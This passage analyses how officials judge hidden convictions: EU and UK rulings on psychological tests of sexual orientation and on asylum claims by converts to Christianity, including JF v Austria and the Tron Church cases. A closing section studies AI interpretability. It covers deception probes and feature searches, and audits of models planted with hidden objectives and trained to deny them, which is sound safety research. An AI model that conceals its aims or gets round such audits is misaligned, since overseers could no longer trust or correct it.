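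The facts suggest why privacy was an easier basis for the ruling than dignity. Filming oneself having sex for an official is plainly degrading, whereas many people have drawn pictures for a psychologist without feeling degraded. The Szeged court specified in its question that nobody had asked about sexual habits or carried out a physical examination. To rule on dignity, the Court of Justice would have had to explain why an inkblot test was degrading. Dignity also can't be balanced against other interests, so a broad ruling might have threatened psychological reports that help applicants, such as those documenting trauma.

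Privacy explains more precisely what was wrong in F's case. The inkblots were harmless in themselves, but the psychologist used them to find out something intimate about a man who was in no position to refuse. The disadvantage of relying on privacy is that a government can try to justify invading it by showing a large enough benefit.

### Wahl and the cost of refusing

Advocate General Nils Wahl had advised the Court to be more permissive. FRA's *CJEU Case C-473/16 / Opinion* (2017) reproduces his proposed answer, under which officials could use a psychologist's opinion, especially to evaluate an applicant's general credibility, on three conditions:

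- The applicant consents, and the examination respects his dignity and private life.
- The methods are sufficiently reliable and relevant to the case.
- The findings do not bind the national courts.

Wahl did not believe that personality tests could reveal whether someone was gay, so his opinion did not endorse Hungary's report. He also wanted judges to be free to disregard experts who were biased or relied on controversial theories. But he left national courts to decide which methods were good enough. That would probably have helped F very little in Szeged, because the forensic institute had already approved the methods.

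Wahl differed most sharply from the Court on consent. He recognised that asylum seekers find it difficult to say no, but thought a refusal "may have certain consequences that the applicant himself has to bear". Ferreira and Venturi objected that a man could then lose his claim for declining a test that proves nothing.

The Court's approach is more consistent than Wahl's, because it treated the pressure to consent as part of what the state had to justify. Wahl made consent one of the safeguards that make the test acceptable, but consent can't protect an applicant who loses credibility by withholding it. His position has some merit, since officials may also draw conclusions when an applicant refuses to show his passport, and that doesn't make the request unlawful. But officials are entitled to ask for a passport whether or not the applicant agrees.

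### Hungary's argument that it had no choice

At the hearing, Hungary's representatives partly blamed the EU Court, arguing that officials had to use tests because the 2014 judgment had stopped them from asking about sexual orientation. As Ferreira and Venturi point out, this misreads the judgment, which forbade detailed questions about sexual practices. Officials could still ask F about his feelings, his relationships and what had happened to him in Nigeria.

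The 2014 judgment also came too late to have caused the testing. Ferri cites a 2011 study by Sabine Jansen and Thomas Spijkerboer, which reported that the Hungarian office was already using the Rorschach and Szondi tests quite often, even for applicants whose accounts were clearly credible.

Still, officials who lose one method may well look for another. When the Czech interior ministry gave up phallometry, it planned to rely on other sexual diagnostic tests. Neither ministry seems to have been willing to decide on the applicant's account alone, and banning a particular test does not change that. Ferreira and Venturi welcomed the judgment in F but regretted that the Court had again given no positive guidance on how officials should assess such claims.

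Officials lose no information by giving up a test that doesn't work, so the lack of a replacement is a poor reason to keep it. Without the psychologist's report, Hungary would still have had an account with no fundamental contradictions, given by a man whose country imprisons gay people. Hungary's representatives told the Court that the account did contain contradictions, but did not specify any.

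Officials can also respond to a ban by refusing more people. Ferri warns that under the new limits authorities might dismiss many claims because the applicants have not shown that they belong to a protected group. Banning a bad test therefore helps genuine applicants only if officials also stop demanding the confirmation it was supposed to provide.

### Would a highly accurate test be lawful?

The judgment in F gives two different answers about whether officials could use a hypothetical psychological test that is painless, has no sexual content and identifies gay men correctly 99 per cent of the time.

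On one reading of the judgment, a more accurate test would not have changed the outcome. The Court called the interference serious because of its "nature and subject matter", and a more accurate test would reveal the same intimate fact, perhaps more completely. The applicant would be under the same pressure to agree. The test would still not be essential, because the directive lets officials accept coherent statements without confirmation. The judges also wrote that their conclusion held "even assuming" that projective tests could identify orientation with a degree of reliability.

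The other reading relies on the fact that proportionality compares a harm with a benefit. The Court thought the benefit small because the results were approximate and F's account was consistent. Neither reason would apply to a 99 per cent accurate test used on someone whose story had serious contradictions. If officials would otherwise refuse 1,000 such applicants, half of them genuine, the test would lead them to accept 495 genuine applicants and five impostors. That is much more than "a degree of reliability". The Court also confined its formal answer to reports based on projective personality tests.

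The second reading seems closer to how the Court reasoned, at least for applicants who would otherwise lose. It would be strange to protect a gay man's privacy by deporting him to a country that would imprison him for being gay. But the 2014 ban might still prevent a government from using an accurate test, because the ban does not depend on accuracy. The Court has not decided whether it extends to tests without sexual content.

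A more accurate test would also make consent less free, just as intimate films put more pressure on other applicants when the films are informative. Officials would have good reason to suspect anyone who declined a 99 per cent accurate test, including a gay man who refused only because he did not want a stranger to examine his desires.

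## Conversion after arrival and the evidence of churches

The psychologist in F's case used inkblots and a drawing to try to learn something private about a stranger. Church members, by contrast, may see an asylum seeker every week for two years, and courts in several countries have had to decide how much weight to give their opinion of his faith. The issue comes up mostly when a person converts after leaving the home country. Lawyers call the resulting claim "sur place", French for "on the spot".

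### Why these conversions arouse suspicion

Several Iranians in the leading cases relied on having become Christians after first giving officials a different reason for seeking asylum. One had told Austrian officials that the secret service had questioned him over his work as a driving instructor. A woman known as MH had told British officials that the Iranian regime took her for a spy. The Herald reported that a man in Glasgow known as MA had first said he was in danger because people perceived him as homosexual.

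An applicant whose first claim has failed has a strong motive to find another, and a conversion is fairly easy to stage. The new claim doesn't depend on past events in the home country, so officials have none to check. Nearly all the evidence comes from the host country, and the applicant can produce much of it by attending church.

But a genuine convert would often leave the same record. A refused applicant may have lived for years in a country where he can go to church without fear, which he could not do at home. Some applicants also arrive disillusioned with Islam. The Upper Tribunal's *PS (Christianity – risk) Iran* (2020), a British ruling that gave guidance for other Iranian cases, found that many Iranians associate Islam with the poverty and repression they have experienced under a religious government. It also mentions an Iranian church elder who believed that some people sought baptism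 only to help them emigrate.

The best sign of a real conversion might be an interest in Christianity that began before it was useful to an asylum claim. MH had shown such an interest at her first appeal in 2018, when she said she had lost faith in Islam and felt drawn to Christianity but did not claim that this put her in danger. According to the Upper Tribunal's *MH (Iran) v The Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2020), the judge thought she had added this to bolster a weak claim. If she had said nothing until her baptism, an official could have asked why she had not mentioned it earlier.

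### JF v Austria

The driving instructor's case went to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which calls him JF. *Bundesamt für Fremdenwesen und Asyl contre JF* (2024) recounts that he applied for asylum in October 2015. He cited the trouble over his work and said that the authorities had pursued him as a student for criticising a Muslim preacher. Austria did not believe him and refused his application, and a court confirmed the refusal in January 2018. In June 2019 he applied again as a Christian.

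This time the officials found that he had converted "out of inner conviction" (as translated in the Court's 2024 press release, *An asylum application based on a religious conversion*), that he actively practised his faith, and that Iran might persecute him for it. They still refused him refugee status, instead giving him a temporary residence permit and subsidiary protection, a lesser status for people who face serious harm at home but do not qualify as refugees.

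The reason was an Austrian rule on repeat applications, under which an applicant who had created the danger himself since leaving home would normally not get refugee status. The rule made an exception for activities that were lawful in Austria and continued a conviction he had already shown in his own country. This exception suits a political exile who goes on criticising a government he opposed at home, but it rarely fits a convert, because converting means giving up the conviction he held there.

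Austria had based its rule on Article 5(3) of the 2011 Qualification Directive, which let states "normally" refuse refugee status on a repeat application when the applicant had created the risk by his own decision. Austria and Germany argued that this allowed them to presume abuse. The Court disagreed. It reasoned that under the rest of Article 5, a well-founded fear can arise from what someone does after leaving home, whether or not those actions continue an earlier conviction. Article 5(3) is an exception to that principle, so courts must read it narrowly. The drafting history also showed that the European Commission had in mind applicants who manufacture their fear.

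The Court concluded that a state may refuse refugee status under this provision only after finding, in the individual case, that the applicant meant to abuse the procedure. Officials must consider all the circumstances, and an applicant's wish to strengthen his claim is only one of them. States may not presume abuse and leave the applicant to disprove it. The Austrian officials had found that JF converted out of conviction. If so, that ruled out abuse, and Austria had to recognise him as a refugee provided he met the other conditions.

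The Court held that a state may deny formal refugee status, and the residence rights that come with it, to someone who converted only to get asylum, even if his government would now persecute him for converting. But he is still a refugee under the Geneva Convention, which forbids states to return refugees to a place where their life or freedom is in danger. He also keeps the few other Convention rights that states cannot opt out of, such as access to the courts and freedom of religion.

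This compromise makes mistakes about sincerity less dangerous. An official who wrongly judges a convert insincere takes away her secure status, which is a serious loss, but does not send her to prison in Iran. The compromise works only if the official then assesses the danger separately and does not assume that an insincere convert has no real reason to fear return. The new regulation has since replaced the 2011 directive, but the Convention's ban on returning refugees has not changed.

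### Should sincerity matter at all?

If a government punishes anyone who accepts baptism abroad, an insincere convert is in as much danger as a sincere one. Officials could then assess the danger he faces without judging whether his faith is sincere. This is the logic behind protecting people for an imputed characteristic.

The England and Wales Court of Appeal accepted a version of this argument in *Danian v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (1999). Thomas Danian, a Nigerian who had come to Britain in 1985, applied for asylum as an opponent of the military government. After the Home Office refused him, he campaigned more visibly. The Observer quoted him on British arms sales to Nigeria, and he wrote to the Nigerian High Commission and met its staff. An adjudicator decided he had done this only to create a claim. The appeal tribunal then held that his bad faith put him outside the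 Geneva Convention, even if Nigeria would persecute him.

The government defended that position by asking the court to read an unwritten exception into the Convention. One judge asked its lawyer whether he would say the same if the man was likely to be tortured, and he answered "Yes". The court rejected the exception because the Convention lists the people it excludes, such as those who have committed crimes against humanity, and people who act in bad faith are not on the list. The judges sent the case back for a tribunal to decide whether Danian had a well-founded fear.

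Danian's case was about politics, but the court cited an American case about religion, Bastanipour v INS (1992). In that case, a federal appeals court considered the claim of an Iranian who had converted to Christianity in prison. The American judges thought the important question was how the Iranian authorities would see the conversion, whether or not it was genuine.

The government worried that the rule would reward people for manufacturing claims. In 1989 an English adjudicator had called it a travesty of justice to let someone qualify by deliberately putting himself in danger. A New Zealand authority feared that this would come close to granting refugee status on demand, which would give dishonest applicants an advantage over honest ones.

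Lord Justice Buxton replied that these applicants still have to prove a well-founded fear, and that someone who suddenly changes his beliefs may find this difficult. UNHCR, which both sides had consulted, accepted that officials could examine such claims more strictly. It added that the home government might never hear of the activities, or might see that they were opportunistic. Buxton also pointed out that European human rights law protects even suspected terrorists from being sent back to torture. He wrote that it would be very surprising if the law did not protect someone who had merely joined an unpopular cause.

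Bad faith was also hard to define. Danian had written about military rule years before his first refusal, so his later campaigning may have been partly sincere and partly meant to help his claim. Many converts probably have mixed motives too. A man might first go to church because a friend says it will help his case, and then keep going because he likes it there.

These replies show that most manufactured claims will fail, but they don't show that the incentive disappears. Suppose a country imprisoned everyone who accepted baptism abroad. Any of its citizens who reached Britain could then obtain protection through a short ceremony, and advisers would soon tell them so. The court's position implies that Britain should protect them anyway. It is hard to see what else a state could do, because refusing would mean sending people to prison as a punishment for lying. An arrangement like Austria's,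 within the limits the EU Court set, at least reduces the reward without removing the protection.

### What Iran does with people who pretended

UNHCR's suggestion that a persecutor might see through a false convert became the central issue in the case of PS. A church had baptised him in 2015, but a judge found that he had converted cynically, to obtain asylum. His lawyers argued that his insincerity made no difference, since Iranian officials would question him at the airport, learn that he had claimed to be a Christian and probably ill-treat him.

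The Upper Tribunal agreed with the first part. Iran questions all returning failed asylum seekers, and those who say they claimed to be Christians would probably face a second, longer interview, where officials would ask them to sign an undertaking renouncing Christianity. A sincere convert who signs has to give up worshipping with others, and one who refuses risks long detention and torture. But a man who never believed can sign at once and explain that he was trying to settle in Britain. The tribunal thought he would be free within hours and would generally face no real risk of serious harm. Religion Clause's *British Tribunal Denies Asylum To Disingenuous Iranian Convert To Christianity* (2020) reports that the tribunal dismissed PS's appeal.

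On these findings, the danger does depend on sincerity, because a false convert in Iran can escape it by disavowing the baptism, without giving up any real belief. The argument for ignoring sincerity works only where the persecutor punishes the baptism itself, whatever the person says about it later. Whether a government does this is a factual question about that country.

It was uncertain how Iranian officials would treat a returnee who told them he had only pretended to convert. The expert witness, Anna Enayat, had said in an earlier case that this "would be okay". In PS she said that officials know people sign disclaimers for tactical reasons and are unlikely to take a returnee's word for it. She explained that the earlier case concerned Kurds and that the question had caught her unprepared. The tribunal still gave her earlier remark some weight because she knew the subject so well.

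The tribunal also had reports on eleven people who had recently returned to Iran, most of whom the authorities had detained. European states had refused asylum to nine of the eleven, and seven later gained recognition as refugees. The tribunal thought it very likely that the returnees had got into trouble because they were real Christians who would not recant, or at least not quickly. That may be right, but this reasoning would make it very difficult to show that false converts are in danger, since any returnee whom Iran detains starts to look sincere. It also suggests that European officials had wrongly refused several genuine converts.

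The tribunal allowed for exceptions. Questioning might last longer, and so become more dangerous, if the returnee had been in trouble with the security services before, had connections to people who interested them, or had actively promoted Christianity online. Attending a church that Iran links to its underground house churches could have the same effect, so an insincere convert's safety can depend on which church he joined. In a later case, a judge had found that a man called MR went to church and accepted baptism only to support a false claim. According to Law & Religion UK's *Asylum* (2020), MR argued that he was still in danger because his church belonged to the Assemblies of God, which Iran associated with the house churches.

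### A conversion that began in Iran

Officials have more to check when an applicant converted in their home country. In September 2026 the Seoul Administrative Court overturned South Korea's refusal of refugee status to an Iranian Christian who had applied in 2020. Lim (2026), in *S. Korean court overturns denial of refugee status for Iranian Christian*, reports that the applicant came from a devout Muslim family and decided to convert after attending a church in Isfahan. The applicant then studied Christianity in Turkey, Armenia and the Philippines and worked as a missionary for an underground house church network. The danger became acute when a colleague was arrested and a member of the Revolutionary Guard warned that the applicant might be next.

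Immigration officials had doubted this account, but the court believed it because it was consistent and concrete, and included details about Christian life in Iran that a non-Christian Iranian would have had trouble knowing. Details of how a secret network operates are harder to look up than the answers to a Bible quiz, and officials may be able to compare them with other reports.

Such knowledge shows that someone took part in the network, but it does not prove belief. That hardly matters here, because the Iranian authorities arrest people for taking part. A convert who first entered a church in Glasgow or Wigan can't offer such evidence and usually relies on the people who met him there.

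### The Tron Church cases

Several members of the Tron Church, an evangelical congregation in Glasgow, gave evidence for two Iranian men, TF and MA. The tribunals thought both men had been dishonest about other parts of their claims and did not believe that they had converted. In August 2018 the Court of Session, Scotland's highest civil court, sent both cases back because the tribunals had in effect decided that the men were liars and then disregarded the church's evidence for not fitting that conclusion.

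Law & Religion UK's *Asylum-seekers and religious conversion* quotes Lord Glennie on what church witnesses can offer. They have watched many people prepare for baptism, and have seen some succeed and some fail. They notice how much a newcomer takes part, what he asks, and whether he seems interested in the answers. Lord Glennie compared them to someone who judges the quality of goods or workmanship from long experience but cannot fully explain how. He called their opinion a kind of expert evidence, "entitled to respect", although the tribunal still had to decide. Lawyers could also question whether an evangelical church's wish to win converts had led to wishful thinking.

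A church elder who approves a false convert may never find out, so long experience could make him more confident without making him more accurate. This makes the comparison with workmanship less convincing, because a carpenter who approves a weak joint will eventually see it break.

The Herald reported that two years later the Home Office dropped its opposition to both men. That allowed them to stay but did not establish whether the witnesses had judged them correctly.

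### The woman at the window

The Upper Tribunal considered the same question in MH's case in 2020. MH began attending a church in Wigan in March 2018, and it baptised her that September. Her main witness was Dr MN, a hospital anaesthetist with several roles in the church. Dr MN believed MH was a true Christian, partly because she had once visited MH's house unannounced and seen her through the window, reading a Farsi Bible and making notes.

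The first judge gave Dr MN's evidence little weight. She had supported one other convert in court and did not know how that appeal had ended, so he doubted that she knew the people she vouched for. He concluded that she had seen only what MH displayed at church. The Upper Tribunal called this reasoning irrational because not knowing the outcome of someone else's appeal did not undermine what she had seen at MH's house. It ordered a new hearing.

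What Dr MN saw through the window is probably the best evidence in the case, because MH apparently did not know that anyone was looking, whereas anyone can sing and pray in front of a congregation that may later write a letter. It does not settle the matter, since an impostor might also have been studying for her interview. But it shows how a witness who knows an applicant can come across conduct that the applicant did not stage for an audience.

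The tribunal also disagreed with Lord Glennie about expertise. Courts expect an expert to draw on a reliable body of knowledge. A doctor who examines scars can use accepted methods to explain how the injuries probably occurred. But there is "no recognised methodology by which the genuineness of an individual's conversion" can be measured, so a church member's opinion on it is not expert evidence. Judges should consider that opinion and decide for themselves how much weight it deserves.

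The tribunal seems right about the label. The EU Court asked whether F's psychologist used methods that the scientific community considers reliable, and a church could not pass that test either. But Dr MN did not need a method to report what she saw. A judge can rely on a witness's observations of an applicant and be more cautious about the witness's conclusions.

The tribunal also did not accept that regular churchgoing is enough. In an earlier case, a High Court judge, Mr Justice Gilbart, had warned that it is "a dangerous thing" to peer into someone's soul, and said he could see no way to test a professed faith except by asking whether the person took an active part in the church. The tribunal thought judges may also consider when the person converted, what they know about their faith and what other members of the congregation think. In February 2026, lawyers were still arguing before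 the Upper Tribunal over how much weight to give church witnesses.

### How a church decides whom to believe

John Taylor, a retired solicitor and former missionary, gave evidence for both men in the Tron Church cases. He has been involved in hundreds of asylum claims over 13 years, according to Article18's *UK courts grapple with church leaders' expertise in assessing asylum-seekers' conversion claims*. When someone asks him for a letter of support, he tells them to come back after six months of involvement in the church. He has no doubt that several people have lied to him.

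Taylor relies partly on conduct, such as the courses people have taken and how steadily they attend, and partly on what he calls the witness of the Holy Spirit. He says he can sometimes tell within weeks that a person is sincere, but he has told others who had come regularly for two or three years that they were chancers. Lawyers can ask about attendance, but they cannot check a spiritual impression. The experiments on lie detection also give reason to doubt strong feelings about who is telling the truth.

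The six-month wait is a sensible filter, but its value depends on how many impostors leave before it ends. In a hypothetical example, 100 people ask for a letter and 60 of them are genuine. If ten genuine people and 20 impostors leave during the wait, 50 of the remaining 70 are genuine, or 71 per cent. But someone facing deportation may be willing to attend church every Sunday for six months. If ten genuine people still leave but all 40 impostors stay, 50 of the remaining 90 are genuine, or 56 per cent, which is lower than the original 60 per cent.

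Some evidence about sincerity comes after the asylum decision. Taylor accepts that his church "undoubtedly" loses people once they have been granted asylum, as one would expect if they were impostors. He attributes much of this to long working hours and family life, and says that many students who profess a faith at university also stop coming. Insincerity and Taylor's explanation could both be partly right. A church could learn more by comparing how often refugees and other new members leave, especially in the months just after a grant of asylum.

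A researcher writing in The Conversation observed 32 appeal hearings and held 38 formal interviews with judges, pastors, applicants and others in Britain and Germany. Most of the pastors she interviewed were careful about whom they baptised and often wanted to see some months of involvement first, though pastors have an obvious interest in describing themselves as careful. She wants officials to make more use of what clergy know. She also found that a conversion that begins as a strategy sometimes becomes genuine. A judge hearing an appeal several years later may miss such a change by asking whether the baptism was sincere, when the danger on return depends on what the applicant believes now.

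### When a church has already accepted the convert

An Iranian convert asked Germany's Federal Constitutional Court whether a court may say that a man is not really a Christian after a church has examined and baptised him. The German constitution guarantees churches the right to run their own affairs, and the convert argued that a court intrudes on that right when it questions a conversion that a church has recognised.

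On 3 April 2020 the court declined to take up his complaint. It accepted part of the argument, agreeing that judges must treat a baptism as valid if the church does and may not decide what correct Christian doctrine is. But church membership does not settle an asylum case, because judges must also decide whether practising the faith is so central to the applicant's identity that he would either practise it at home and face persecution or suffer seriously from having to give it up. They may consider his life story, his reasons for converting, his knowledge of the religion and how he practises it.

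The distinction makes sense in law. Churches baptise people for their own reasons and may welcome someone whose faith is weak, in the hope that it will grow. A baptism doesn't establish what the asylum office needs to know, and treating it as conclusive would put pressure on clergy to act as immigration officers. Yet the court's question about identity is at least as hard as the one about sincerity. Judges must predict how much a man would suffer without a faith he may have had for only two years, using the same evidence they had for judging his sincerity.

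### Abdul Ezedi

On 31 January 2024 Abdul Ezedi, an Afghan refugee, attacked a woman and her two young daughters with a corrosive chemical in Clapham, south London. He drowned in the Thames soon afterwards. He had come to Britain in 2016, and the Home Office had refused him asylum. In 2018 a court gave him a suspended prison sentence for sexual offences. A tribunal judge allowed his asylum appeal in 2020 after accepting that he had become a Christian and would be in danger in Afghanistan.

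Many people concluded that he had fooled a church. Case papers that the tribunal later released to news organisations showed that the Home Office had disputed the conversion, and that a Baptist minister who knew Ezedi through his church had given evidence for him. The judge found the minister persuasive. The system had therefore worked much as Lord Glennie recommended, with a witness who knew the applicant giving evidence and a judge deciding.

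In March 2024 the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee questioned clergy and church officials about such claims. Matthew Firth, a former parish priest in Darlington, described a "conveyor belt" of asylum seekers brought to his church for baptism. The Church of England had replied that parish records showed only 15 baptisms in ten years of people who might have been asylum seekers, and that Firth had performed seven of them himself. Firth said he had stopped the practice, which would help explain the low number. Other church representatives told the MPs that deciding asylum claims was the state's job. Nobody could give the committee a reliable national figure for false conversions.

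Ezedi's crime, like the suspected offences in the Finnish decisions, is very weak evidence about his faith. The risk he posed to others was a separate question, since the Geneva Convention allows a state to return a refugee who has committed a particularly serious crime and is a danger to the community, whatever he believes. Newspapers reported that acquaintances had regarded him as a practising Muslim and that he had a Muslim funeral. The acquaintances' accounts are more relevant than the attack, if they are accurate. The funeral is weaker evidence because other people arranged it, and he could in any case have lost his Christian faith after 2020.

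If Ezedi did deceive the minister, his case shows that a church witness can be wrong, as Taylor had already admitted, but not how often this happens. If churches vouch for 1,000 converts, they will support ten impostors if they are right 99 per cent of the time, and 400 if they are right 60 per cent of the time. One notorious case is compatible with either figure. Baptism does not guarantee asylum. Emad al Swealmeen, who died when his bomb exploded outside a Liverpool hospital in 2021, had also become a Christian, and the Home Office had refused his claim.

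Refusing a genuine convert gets much less attention than accepting a false one, because the consequences are out of sight. In January 2014, Norway returned a man to Iran who said he had become a Christian. The Upper Tribunal knew what had happened to him only because a Norwegian refugee organisation had kept track of him. The organisation reported that the Iranian authorities held him for several weeks and tortured him before he escaped to Turkey.

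## Inspecting an AI model's internals for hidden aims

Pastors, psychologists and asylum officials have to infer a person's convictions from what that person says and does. Researchers studying an AI language model can record every number it computes while producing an answer, and can repeat the same question as often as they like, but they have no reliable way to tell what the numbers mean.

Researchers want to inspect a model's internals because its description of its own aims is weak evidence. Developers train a chat model partly by rewarding some outputs and penalising others. If they reward the statement that the model aims to be helpful and honest, the model will produce that statement more often, whatever else training has taught it to do.

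*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can easily change what a model says about its behaviour without changing the behaviour. The researchers trained models to have hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. At first the models often disclosed these behaviours when asked. The researchers collected the disclosures, had another model rewrite them without the revealing parts, and trained the models on the rewritten versions. Afterwards the models disclosed the behaviours far less often but still behaved in the same way. Their denials resulted from the second round of training, so they were almost no evidence of how the models behaved.

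### How researchers build a probe

A model's internals include its weights, which stay fixed once training ends, and its activations, which the model computes from the weights and whatever text it is processing. The model splits text into small pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has its own list of activations, usually thousands of numbers long.

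A probe is a small classifier that looks for a property such as deception in these lists. Researchers usually build one in four steps:

1. They collect answers that they can label honest or deceptive, often by instructing the model to tell the truth in some and to lie in others.
2. They record the activations at a chosen layer, for example at the last token of each answer.
3. They use a standard statistical method, logistic regression, to find a weight for each number in the list. Multiplying every activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a score, and the method chooses weights that give deceptive answers high scores and honest ones low scores.
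4. They set a threshold above which an answer counts as deceptive, and try the probe on answers it was not trained on.

If *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant, the score is *s* = *w*·*h* + *b*, and the probe's estimate of the probability of deception is 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) also describes a simpler design, in which researchers average the activations for the deceptive answers, subtract the average for the honest ones, and score a new answer by how far it lies in that direction. In another design, they follow each answer with the question "Was your last response deceptive?", fill in "No" themselves, and read the activations at that point. Because the reply is always "No", its wording can't help the probe tell deceptive answers from honest ones.

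### What a probe has learned to detect

A probe trained to tell lies from honest answers learns whatever separates the two groups, which may not be deception. *Rift* (2026) reports an experiment on a small model with true and false answers about 12 facts in each of three subjects. A probe trained only on geography perfectly separated the lies about science and history from the honest answers. But the lies in all three subjects came from the same template, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template.

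A probe's training examples matter more than its mathematics. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight earlier probes, all simple weighted sums, and found that they differed mainly in their training data. Developers called some of them deception probes, but these had in effect learned to detect lies. Although lying and deception overlap, a model can state a falsehood without intending to mislead, as in fiction, and it can mislead with carefully chosen truths.

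*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested how well probes trained on one kind of truth work on others in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. A probe trained on any one of five kinds worked on the other four. The same probes did poorly on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, and on examples designed to separate the true answer from the one the user expects.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) measured what researchers lose by using a single probe for every type of deception. It scored probes by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. The best universal probe improved AUC by only about three percentage points. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by almost eleven, but the researchers made that choice after seeing the results. The wording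 of the instructions that produced the honest and deceptive examples accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in performance. The paper advises developers to decide which kind of deception worries them and use a probe made for it. That is sensible for a known risk, but someone looking for an unknown aim can't say in advance what form the deception will take.

Earlier probes also flagged honest answers as deceptive. If deception is rare in ordinary use, most alarms could be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. For the same reason, many of the men who fail a fairly accurate phallometric test would be genuine claimants.

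### Searching for features

A probe can find only the property its builders chose. To look for properties they haven't thought of, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a combination of a few items, called features, from a very large dictionary. Researchers label each feature by reading the passages of text on which it is most active and describing what those passages have in common. A dictionary can contain millions of features, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes a way to have language models write and score the labels.

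Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used this method on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the company's analysis, the features included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

It is easy to read too much into such feature labels. A feature that is active on passages about guilt may also be active when the model summarises a novel about a guilty man. Researchers can strengthen or weaken a feature and see whether the output changes. If it does, the feature influences the answer, which is much better evidence than a label but still doesn't establish that the model has a lasting aim.

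### A hidden objective with a known answer

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted a hidden objective in a model and gave the model to auditors. The researchers therefore knew the correct answer, which asylum offices do not when they judge a claim.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how such a model was made. Developers often train chat models with a reward model, a separate system that scores answers. The researchers wrote documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate and scoring answers lower if they advise seeing a doctor. They trained the model on these documents, then trained it to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Its hidden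 objective was to produce whatever it had learned reward models score highly.

Sheshadri and colleagues recount that four teams then investigated the model without being told its objective, and three found it. This shows that investigators can uncover an aim that a model's own statements conceal. It is less clear how much inspecting the internals helped, because success in the early work on this model depended heavily on access to its training data. A later automated investigator succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the documents about the Oxford study, and failed with one that had not been trained on them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the first autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents. Such a search might miss an aim that arose by accident, since there may be no documents describing it.

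### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Results from one model can't establish which methods work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model not to disclose them. An AI investigator made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools. In each attempt, it submitted ten guesses about the model's planted behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

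With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6 and 58 per cent, and none of them read the model's internals. They used a helper model to generate many unusual prompts that made the target complete raw text, write the user's next message, or continue an answer someone else had begun. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. When made to write the user's messages, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the investigator to discover the favouritism.

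Tools that read or altered the internals helped mainly with the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against disclosure. For these targets, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. For targets with the stronger training, the investigator did slightly worse with the tools than with conversation alone. More generally, training can make internal signals less reliable.

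One of these tools pushed the models' activations in a direction associated with honesty. The success rate fell to 22.3 per cent, because the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the investigator followed the false leads. So an admission obtained by changing a model's internals needs as much checking as a denial.

The comparison may understate how much inspecting internals can help. The investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and it sometimes failed to use the right evidence when it had it. In one case the features pointed to competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and never found that the model was cheating on programming tests. But the planted behaviours came from narrow extra training, which can leave unusually clear traces, so real hidden aims may be harder to find.

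### Translating activations into text

In Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to make activations readable without deciding in advance what to look for. They trained one copy of a model to describe a list of activations in words, and a second copy to rebuild the list from the description alone. Because nobody knows what an activation encodes, they counted a description as good if it led to an accurate reconstruction. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

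An automated investigator with this tool could identify the hidden objective in a version of the Marks model without seeing any training data. In a typical success, it asked for a recipe, noticed that the recipe included chocolate, and found descriptions linking the chocolate to known biases of reward models. This is an advance on the earlier audit, but the describing model started as a copy of the target. It had therefore already learned from the Oxford documents and may have drawn on that knowledge as well as on the activations. The result also depended on the layer. At a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not the reward models that connected them, so an auditor who looked only there could have missed the objective.

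The descriptions also contain many false statements, including invented quotations and the names of people who don't appear in the text. General themes are more reliable than details, and so are claims that recur over several tokens. Researchers established this by comparing the descriptions with the text the model had read, but they can't check claims about the model's aims this way.

A case from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 shows why interpretation matters. Researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. A second method supported part of this account by showing that the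 model had worked out 491 before it used the calculator.

### Which answers are really deceptive?

Every probe depends on labelled examples, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have examples they can trust. They want to detect strategic deception, which they define as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. Labelling an answer as strategically deceptive therefore requires a view of what the model believes and wants. They count a model as having a belief to the extent that assuming it does helps to predict its behaviour.

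Some apparently deceptive behaviour may be only a habit. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden misleads its owner, perhaps only because it has learned that whining opens doors. Similarly, researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, and it is probably responding to the name rather than trying to make Alice believe something. To tell habit from strategy, a researcher has to change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour changes as a strategy would.

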